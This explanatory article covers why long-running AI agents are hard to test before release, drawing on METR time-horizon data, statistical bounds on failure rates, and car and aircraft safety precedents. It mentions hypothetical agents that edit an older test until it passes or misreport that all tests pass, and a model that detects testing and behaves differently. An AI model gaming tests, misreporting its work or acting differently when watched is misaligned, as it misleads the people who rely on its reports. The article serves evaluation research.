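# Why long-horizon AI agents are hard to evaluate before deployment

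## Agents, trajectories and what testing before release is for

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, and receives the result, until the task ends. Developers test agents before release to find out what they can do and whether they are safe to hand to users. This testing has become harder as agents' tasks have grown from a few minutes to hours or days. A long task contains many choices, and each choice changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one. There are soon more possible sequences of events than developers can test, and the ones they see may differ from what happens in ordinary use.

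### The agent loop

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes some invoices a cent too high. The work might go like this.

1. The agent searches the code for the function that computes invoice totals, and the search returns three files.
2. It opens the likeliest file and finds that the function rounds each line of the invoice before adding the lines up.
3. It writes a small test that reproduces the wrong total. The test fails, as it should.
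4. It changes the function so that it adds first and rounds afterwards.
5. It runs all the shop's tests. The new one passes, but an older one, for the monthly tax export, now fails, because the export relied on the old rounding.
6. It has several ways forward. It can correct the export, undo the change and try another, ask the developer, or edit the older test until it passes.

The agent's edit at step 4 created the choice at step 6, which did not exist when the developer typed the request. A different edit would have led to a different choice or to none.

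The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the searches and edits, feeds the results back to the model, keeps a record and stops the loop. A run is one attempt at the task, and its trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The task's horizon is the number of dependent steps it needs. This task needs about six, while rebuilding the whole invoicing system may take thousands.

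A long horizon is often confused with a long context or long-term memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a preprint that surveys 1,547 papers, distinguishes the three. A long horizon is a property of the task, whoever attempts it. A long context is a property of the model, which can take in a lot of text at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available in a later one. A harness can carry a long task through a short context by summarising as it goes, but the summaries may drop a detail such as the export's dependence on the old rounding. A model that can take in an entire code base may still start each session with no memory of earlier ones. So testing a model with questions about a very long document gives only weak evidence of how it will behave over five hundred steps, when most of those steps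 follow from its own earlier ones.

The same model behaves differently in different harnesses, so a test result describes a model and harness together. On ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, Meta's Muse Wonder Full model scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The choice of model generally affected scores more than the choice of harness, but the harness made a bigger difference for stronger models than for weaker ones. A developer who changes the harness after testing therefore releases something slightly different from what it tested.

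### Two questions a test can ask

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before people can use it for real work. Testers use it to answer two questions that need different kinds of evidence.

One is about capability, meaning whether the agent can do a task at all, such as fixing the invoice bug, finding a security hole or carrying out a week of research. Testers can investigate this under the conditions that suit the agent best. They can choose the harness, allow many attempts and fix unrelated problems that get in the agent's way. A single genuine success shows that the agent has the capability. Failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the agent might have succeeded with a better harness or a larger budget.

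The other question is about tendency, meaning what the agent does when nobody directs it to misbehave. At step 6 the agent is plainly able to edit the older test until it passes, and the developer wants to know how often it will. "Tendency" here refers to a frequency and implies nothing about motives. That frequency depends on which situations are counted.

A little arithmetic makes the dependence plain. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of real runs that reach situation *s*, and *q*(*s*) the probability that the agent misbehaves once there. If each run counts under one such situation, the overall rate of misbehaviour is

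rate = Σ *p*(*s*) × *q*(*s*).

Suppose an agent tampers with tests in 10% of the runs where its fix has broken something else, and never otherwise. If this situation arises in 1% of real runs, the true rate of tampering is 0.1%. A test programme whose tasks never include the situation will measure a rate of zero, however many runs it makes. One that builds it into half its tasks will measure 5%. Both figures are accurate for the tasks tested, but neither is the rate users will encounter. To estimate that rate, testers need either a sample of situations that resembles real use or a good idea of how common each kind of situation is. A test programme's coverage is the share of situations that matter, weighted by how often they occur, that it has sampled.

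OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from practice, that to be most useful, an evaluation should match both the mix and the length of trajectories in real deployment. Length matters because some situations only arise late, such as the tax export, which a test that stops after three steps would never reach.

ShellBench draws on more than 10 million anonymised real interactions with agents and scores safety requirements separately from results. UA.News reports that about 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety criterion. A test that checked only whether the job got done would have passed all of them. In one task, about handing over a laptop, agents failed to recognise and hide a confidential token in 18.6% of attempts. The 10% isn't a clean measure of tendency, since an agent that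 overlooks a school pick-up, as in another of the benchmark's cases, has probably just missed something.

### How long agents now work

How long an agent runs is different from how hard its task is, but news coverage often confuses the two. Most figures on run length come from the companies themselves. In its July post, OpenAI wrote of models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic claimed by late 2025 that its Claude model could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a Slack-style chat application in that time. Inside OpenAI, the agents' working time per researcher per day has grown from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" of eight hours each, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That last figure adds up the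 time of agents working in parallel, since by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four at once. It measures how much work goes on without a person watching each step, not how long any single run lasts.

The standard measure of difficulty is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, California, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. A two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. METR warns against this reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its estimates, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR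 also doesn't count a series of short tasks as a long one, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in its sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

To get the number, METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and times them, and uses estimates where it has no reliable timings. It then launches six independent runs of the agent on each task and fits a curve to the results. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

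*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

The estimates have risen very fast. In the table below, the values down to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR added the next model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. The last row is second-hand and comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relies on The Information's account of an update that METR published on 20 November.

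| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. By January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at 89 days for the period since 2024. The November figure, again as reported by Faisal, is 3.6 months.

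The bracket beside Claude Opus 4.6 reflects a shortage of tasks in METR's suite that are hard enough for the model to fail. To place a model on its chart, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, which left little evidence for an upper limit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks take people between one second and 16 hours. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

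The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The models did much less well on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

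The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

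Another objection, made by Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability, and the figures support him. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Fitting the formula to those two points gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That number should not be taken as a finding. METR declines to publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But this kind of data barely covers the part of the curve that matters to a developer worried about an agent that does something harmful once in a thousand runs.

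Agents also do worse on real work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents improved from 23% to 46% success on actual research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Using such company data, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment. The corresponding extrapolations from the benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of that gap arises because METR's human times are for a capable newcomer, and someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. The remaining gap is still large, and it is a first sign that results on tidy tasks do not carry over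 unchanged to real work.

### Two reasons why testing falls short

OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model whose failures its tests had missed. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," it wrote in its July post, adding that test conditions will never perfectly match those of actual use. A long task allows so many trajectories that any affordable set of runs is a tiny sample of them. A full METR evaluation comes to roughly a thousand runs and takes at least one to two weeks. The tests also differ from real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of further differences, including that no other agents take part and that few tasks punish mistakes. More runs would sample more trajectories but wouldn't make the tests more realistic. Longer, more lifelike tasks would make them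 more realistic, but each run would cost more, so the same budget would buy fewer runs.

OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since it favours releasing models in stages and learning from use, which is how the company already works. Either claim could also be true without making evaluation much harder. There might be astronomically many trajectories but only a few kinds, so that a modest sample catches everything important. Tests might differ from real use in many details that don't affect the agent's behaviour. Whether long-horizon agents are hard to evaluate or just tedious depends on how much their behaviour varies from one trajectory to the next and whether it changes between testing and real use.

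## How many trajectories there are and what clean test runs can show

Suppose an agent can take any of *b* distinct actions at each step, and the environment can respond to each action in *o* distinct ways. One step then has *b* × *o* possible outcomes, two steps have (*b* × *o*)^2, and a run of *T* steps has

number of trajectories = (*b* × *o*)^*T*.

If an agent has three possible actions at each step and the environment has two possible responses, a 20-step task has about 3.7 × 10^15 trajectories and a 200-step task has about 10^155. A million agents that each finished one run a minute would need about 7,000 years to work through the 20-step task, even if no run repeated another. No amount of hardware would be enough for the 200-step task. Real agents have far more than three options. A coding agent, for example, can type any command, and the reply can be any text.

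There are too many possible trajectories to test them all. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that it can't put a model in every possible environment, and says it relies on evaluations and on observations in more limited settings. The number of trajectories is less obviously a problem for testers who only want a sample.

### Why the count proves less than it seems

Two hundred tosses of a coin can come out in about 10^60 ways, yet anyone can check whether the coin is roughly fair by tossing it a few hundred times. The person tossing wants the probability of heads and has no need to see every sequence. A tester who wants to know how often an agent does harm is in a similar position. The quantity of interest is

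*P*(harm) = Σ *P*(*τ*), summed over all harmful trajectories *τ*.

Trajectories that the agent never takes add nothing to this sum, however many there are. Many of the others differ only in ways that don't affect the result. For example, an agent fixing the invoice bug can open its three files in six orders and name its new test in countless ways.

How precisely testers can estimate *P*(harm) depends on the number of runs they sample, not the number of possible trajectories. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

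On a long task, testers can't set the unlikely trajectories aside and concentrate on the likely ones, because practically every run follows a trajectory that nobody has seen before. Suppose that at each step one of the six outcomes has a 90% chance and the other five share the remaining 10%. On a 20-step task, the most likely trajectory accounts for 12% of all runs, and a tester will soon have seen the common ones. On a 200-step task, even the most likely trajectory occurs less than once in a billion runs. Testers therefore have to hope that the trajectories fall into a manageable number of kinds, and that runs of the same kind are about equally safe.

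Even then, tests can miss rare failures. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, a test programme of 1,000 runs has a 9.5% chance of including at least one such failure, while a million runs after deployment will include about a hundred.

### What a clean set of runs shows

Suppose an agent goes through *n* independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate per run is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

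*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Cost at 16 hours a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 480 agent-hours |
| 300 | 1% | 4,800 agent-hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 48,000 agent-hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 480,000 agent-hours |

The true failure rate may well be zero, but from the runs alone testers can claim only that it is below the bound. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer who wanted to claim a rate below 1% and saw one failure would need about 475 runs instead of 300. For someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely, 300 clean runs give only about even odds that the next 300 will be clean too.

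Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. Kaur uses the underlying mathematics to work out when a clean result is good evidence that a model produces harmful output at half a suspected rate rather than at the full rate. The calculation assumes a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the suspected rate is 1%, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. At 0.1% the factor is only 1.3, and at 0.01% a clean result barely shifts the odds.

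One observed harm is sometimes weaker evidence than a clean record. If the suspected rate is 0.1%, one harmful output among the 520 shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5, slightly more than a clean record would shift them the other way. If the suspected rate is 1%, one harmful output is evidence for the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five. One harmful output is more informative than a clean record only when the suspected rate is below about 0.13%. These comparisons concern only how often harm occurs, and a single failure that testers can reproduce still shows that the model is capable of it.

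Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Even 100,000 clean trials could not double the odds in favour of safety if the suspected rate of harm were below about 0.0014%. Those trials are single prompts, which cost very little. For a developer who can afford 3,000 long agent runs, the corresponding threshold is about 0.05%. These figures assume passive sampling. Kaur's formula also covers searches designed to provoke failures, which can yield much more evidence per run if they succeed far more often against unsafe models than safe ones.

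### Precedents from cars and aircraft

Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem a decade ago. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

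That is the easiest of the three questions they considered. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so one may want to estimate the fatality rate, say to within 20%. Precision depends on the number of failures observed, and this estimate requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles. The table compares their results with those from the same formulas applied to an agent that fails in about 1% of its 16-hour runs.

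| What the test should show | Cars, against 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Agents, against failure in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher (and no failures occur) | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 300 runs, 4,800 agent-hours |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 9,600 runs, 154,000 agent-hours |
| The rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles, 500 years | 12,400 runs, 198,000 agent-hours |

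The last row matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one. That comparison takes about forty times as many runs as a clean record does, and smaller improvements take more runs to detect.

On these figures, agents look easier to test than cars because a developer can run many copies of an agent at once. A thousand copies would finish the testing in the last row in a little over eight days. For a failure rate of 1%, the obstacle is the cost of computing and of checking the results. That cost grows tenfold with every tenfold fall in the rate, so to bound the rate at one in 100,000, the same thousand copies would have to work for 200 days without a failure. Cars have the advantage of collecting their test miles in real traffic. Most agent testing takes place in artificial environments, however many copies a developer runs.

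Kalra and Paddock also found that testing can work for reported crashes. Driving 1.6 million miles without one, which would take the same fleet about a month, would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Showing that they crash 20% less often than people would still take about three years, and showing the same improvement for injuries would take more than seven. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety for deaths or injuries. They recommend combining it with simulation and other methods, along with pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in, but they expect some uncertainty to remain.

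Engineers of aircraft software faced this problem earlier and with stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this target would fail about once in 10^10 hours. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

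The two NASA researchers also examined whether testers could demonstrate reliability by fixing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Testing and fixing remove common faults quickly, but rare ones remain because they hardly ever show up. Each fix also produces a new program, just as retraining an agent after a failure produces a new model, so the old model's clean runs don't strictly count as evidence about the new one.

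*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published by Littlewood and Strigini the same year, reached a similar conclusion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites both papers in discussing the limits of statistical testing. It reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while noting that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

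Coding agents aren't expected to meet the standards of flight software, but even Butler and Finelli's middle category, "moderate reliability", requires a system to fail less than once in 1,000 hours. An agent that fails in 1% of 16-hour runs fails about once in 1,600 hours. So 300 clean runs, which take 4,800 agent-hours, are just enough to place an agent at the bottom of that category.

### Risk that builds up over a run

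The calculation for aircraft software starts from the risk of each input. For agents the natural unit is the step. If each step has the same chance *p* of a harmful mistake, whatever happened before, then the chance that a run of *T* steps contains at least one is

*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

If *p* is 0.01%, the risk is 0.1% for a 10-step task, 9.5% for a 1,000-step task, and 63% for a 10,000-step task. If a developer tests an agent on 10-step tasks and then lets customers use it for 1,000-step tasks, the risk per run is nearly a hundred times higher than in testing, even though the agent is the same.

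Taken literally, this formula implies that long tasks are not hard to evaluate, although it is often used to argue that they are. If every step carries the same risk, 30,000 clean steps give the same bound of 0.01% per step whether a tester observes them in 3,000 short runs or 30 long ones. The formula then converts this into a bound for a run of any length. Developers could therefore do all their testing on short tasks, which cost little to run, and calculate the risk of longer ones.

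Long runs are hard to replace with short ones only if the risk of failure at step 800 differs from the risk at step 8. In a footnote, Butler and Finelli write that if the failure rate changes over time, testers must estimate it separately for each moment of interest, by putting the system into a random state appropriate to that moment and then feeding it random inputs. They considered estimating the failure rate of the most reliable systems intractable even if the rate is constant, and expected a changing rate to be worse.

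Some tests of dangerous capabilities use a similar method to assess whether an agent could complete a harmful task with many stages, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Since complete successes are rare, testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state just before each one, and give it a few attempts there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how reassuring it is if the agent never succeeds in these attempts.

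An agent's chance of finishing a task depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose it has a small chance *p* of passing each of *k* milestones on a given try, and gets *B* tries in total across all milestones. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about *B* × *p*^*k*. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (*B* × *p*)^*k* / *k*!. With four milestones, a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing each, and 100 tries, an agent that keeps its progress is about 40,000 times as likely to finish.

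The same test record can therefore support very different claims. In the paper's example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If each failure sends it back to the start, testers can say with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they can make the same claim for only 10 attempts. An agent that works for days and saves its files will often be closer to the second case, so a test record that looks sufficient for an agent that starts over may be too small for one that keeps its progress.

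### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/*n* bound holds if the runs are independent, if situations occur as often in testing as in real use, and if the testers recognise every failure. All three conditions are harder to meet with long-running agents.

Runs are not independent when testers repeat the same tasks. Three hundred runs might consist of ten tasks with thirty runs each. If the task alone determines whether the agent fails, these count as only ten observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. The effective number of observations is usually somewhere between 10 and 300. The standard approximation from survey statistics is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 300 runs to the equivalent of 77 independent runs and raises the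 bound to 3.8%.

Published results often don't allow this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' documents. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs on one task. Anthropic's were counts of tasks on which the agent had 30 attempts, and in the report on Google's Gemini, the agent had between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these is a count of independent trials, which the formula requires, and a 0% reported without the number of runs doesn't support any bound. The preprint covered only the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

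Events within one run can also depend on each other, as in this example adapted from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, with some details invented. Suppose a harmful task has two stages, and in 1% of runs a wrongly set permission lets the agent succeed at both, while in all other runs it fails at both. Testing each stage separately from a fresh start will find a 1% success rate for each. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the agent completes the whole task in 0.01% of runs, but the true figure is 1%. Both measurements are correct, but multiplying them wrongly assumes that the stages are independent.

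Recognising failures is harder in a long run than in a short answer. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that an agent's task often has many acceptable outcomes, so testers can't compare the result with a single correct one. A traditional program may stop with an error message where it goes wrong, but an agent can fail without one and show the consequences many steps later. A reviewer who checks each action separately may approve all of them and miss what they lead to together. For this reason, OpenAI recommended in its July post that safeguards check both whether each action is allowed and what outcome the sequence is working towards.

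The records are often too long for people to read in full, so developers would like models to review them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested how well models can find the step where a run first goes wrong. Human annotators marked every step of 2,620 agent runs from software engineering, computer use and scientific work, and noted the first failure in each. Current models could not locate the failures, though the preprint also reports that models can learn to do so. Locating the step is harder than noticing that a run has failed, so the result doesn't show that model reviewers would miss most failed runs. It is more worrying for harm that happens midway through a run that ends well, because no bad outcome would prompt a reviewer to look for it.

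If reviewers catch a fraction *d* of failures, *n* runs with no recorded failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(*d* × *n*). For 300 runs, the bound is 2% if reviewers catch half of the failures and 10% if they catch a tenth. Testers can estimate *d* by planting known failures among the records and counting how many the reviewers find, provided that the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

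Sampling the wrong situations does more damage. Suppose that a share *u* of real runs enters some kind of situation that the tests don't include. Clean tests reveal nothing about what the agent does there, and in the worst case it always fails. The bound on the real failure rate is then

(1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*.

If 5% of real runs enter untested situations, 300 clean runs bound the real rate at about 6%, and 30,000 bound it at about 5%. Further runs of the same kind can't lower the bound below *u*. This worst case is very pessimistic, and a developer may have good reasons to expect sensible behaviour in new situations, but those reasons have to come from something other than the clean runs.

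The same gap affects tests that start from prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that an agent is no more likely to succeed from states it reaches on its own than from those the testers set up, and they note that the test does not check this assumption. An agent that has reached a milestone on its own may have notes, saved passwords or half-finished tools that a prepared state lacks.

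A model may also detect that it is being tested and act differently, which would make the test unrepresentative however well its tasks match real ones. Kaur observes that more data wouldn't help in that case. If the model follows one policy whenever it detects a test, further runs provide no evidence about the policy it follows elsewhere.

Developers can make their test runs more independent by using more tasks with fewer runs each, and they can recognize more failures by paying for better review. Before release, they have little evidence about the mix of situations in real use, especially if the new model can take on tasks that nobody gave to the old one.

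### Measuring how much the tests cover

For ordinary software, engineers can measure how thorough a set of tests is. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that they execute, so a condition is fully covered only if the tests make it both true and false. A mutation score is the share of small, deliberately planted faults that the tests detect.

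These measures reveal little about an agent, because most of its behaviour isn't determined by the code. The harness that runs the invoice agent may be a simple loop, so one run of any task executes nearly all of it and gives almost perfect coverage. But the model's billions of numerical weights determine whether the agent corrects the tax export or tampers with its test, and they contain no branch for that choice that a tester could mark as covered.

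Huo and colleagues report that agent developers have no widely accepted substitute. Teams choose unusual cases by hand, group similar user requests and sample from each group, or inspect some of the trajectories. They decide for themselves when they have tested enough. These choices can leave large gaps. In open-source agent projects, only about 7 to 8% of tests concern requirements such as security, privacy and performance.

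A better measure, they suggest, would track which tool-use patterns, memory states, ways of delegating work and side effects on the environment the tests have covered. It would also have to account for chance, since an agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation. This would still require many runs, though fewer than testing every trajectory. Ten tool-use patterns, five memory states and five sets of permissions make 250 combinations. Bounding the failure rate at 1% in each would take 75,000 clean runs, or 1.2 million agent-hours at 16 hours a run.

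Testers don't need the same assurance about every combination, because some are common in real use and others practically never occur. Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how much a sample has missed. If *n* runs include *f* kinds of situation that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next run enters a new kind is about *f*/*n*. A developer who sorts 1,000 runs into kinds and finds 80 that occurred only once should expect about 8% of further runs to bring something new. This estimates the share *u* in the formula above, but only if the 1,000 runs come from the same mix of situations as real use. If they come from the developer's own test tasks, the estimate shows how well the runs have explored those tasks but not what customers will ask for.

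The estimate also depends on how narrowly testers define each kind. If every trajectory is its own kind, nearly all of them occur once and the estimate approaches 100%. If all coding tasks count as one kind, the estimate falls to almost nothing, and the tax export is averaged in with every other task. A useful division groups situations in which the agent behaves alike, so testers should check that failure rates within each group are similar before relying on it. This is harder for long tasks because two runs may reach the same file, with the same error on the screen, after very different histories. They belong in one group only if those histories make little difference to what the agent does next.

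## Why an agent's earlier steps change its later behaviour

At each step *t*, an agent's model reads the run's history *H*ₜ, which records everything that has happened since the user made the request, and then chooses an action.

1. The model picks an action *a*ₜ, with probability *M*(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ).
2. The environment returns a response *r*ₜ, with probability *E*(*r*ₜ | *H*ₜ, *a*ₜ).
3. Both join the history, so that *H*ₜ₊₁ = (*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

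The probability of a whole trajectory *τ* is the product of these probabilities over all steps:

*P*(*τ*) = Π *M*(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ) × *E*(*r*ₜ | *H*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Path dependence means that every factor here can depend on all the actions and responses that came before it, unlike a coin toss, which doesn't depend on earlier tosses.

An agent's earlier steps affect its later ones through both the environment and the text the model reads. A file the agent deleted stays deleted even if the harness removes the record of the deletion from the history to save space. The model can also be misled by a mistaken note in the history when nothing is wrong with the environment.

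### Two runs from the same request

Suppose two copies of the invoice agent receive the same request, take the same first four steps, and then run the shop's tests. In run A, the test for the monthly tax export fails, as it did before. In run B, the tax office's test server is offline, so the testing software skips that test and reports that all the others passed.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
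| 5 | The tax export test fails | The tax export test doesn't run, and the rest pass |
| 6 | The agent opens the export code | The agent writes "all tests pass" in its notes |
| 7 | It corrects the export | It releases the new rounding |
| 8 | It runs the tests again and they all pass | It recalculates last year's stored invoices |
| Result | Invoices and exports are right | Invoices are right, exports are wrong |

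Both runs use the same model, and one different response was enough to separate them. The difference can also outlast the task. Suppose the tax office rejects an export file in both runs a hundred steps later. The two agents will probably respond differently to the same error message. The agent in run A has read the export code and found that it depends on the rounding. The agent in run B has a note that seems to rule out the rounding as the cause, so it may start changing other code that works.

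Testers whose server never goes offline won't see run B. But many differences between runs, such as the order in which an agent opens its files, disappear by themselves. The agent in run B could also have returned to the course of run A by noticing the missing test and waiting for the server. How hard long runs are to evaluate depends on whether such differences tend to grow or fade.

### When mistakes compound

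Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn a task by copying a teacher's recorded choices. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability *e* per step in the situations that the teacher encounters. Ross and Bagnell showed that it can make on the order of *eT*^2 mistakes over *T* steps, because a mistake can lead it into situations that the teacher never entered, where it has no examples to follow. If it stayed in situations that the teacher encounters, it would make about *eT* mistakes.

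*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The first mistake happens at step *t* with probability *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t*−1). In the worst case, the learner goes wrong at every step from then on, which spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore

Σ *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t*−1) × (*T* − *t* + 1), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

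When *eT* is small, this is about *eT*^2/2. The table gives the result for an error rate of 0.1% per step, along with two milder cases. In one, a mistake affects only the step where it happens. In the other, the learner has a 20% chance of recovering at each later step.

| Steps in the run | Spoiled steps if mistakes have no lasting effect | If the chance of recovery is 20% per step | If the learner never recovers |
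|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 368 |

If an agent never recovers from a mistake, a run of 100 steps has about 90 times as many spoiled steps as a run of 10. If it has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, each mistake spoils about five steps on average, so in long runs the number of spoiled steps grows only in proportion to the run's length.

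*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that the quadratic bound assumes a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, with *e* as the error rate in the situations the teacher encounters. The bound is a worst case, but some problems reach it. In one, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous item, so a wrong prediction becomes the input for the next.

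They also prove a milder bound of *c* × *e* × *T*, where *e* is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and *c* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can correct the mistake within a few steps, *c* is small and the bound grows linearly with *T*. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, *c* can be as large as *T*, and the bound can again grow quadratically.

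The training method DAgger lets the learner act, asks the teacher what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, and retrains the learner with those answers added to its training data. It did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros*.

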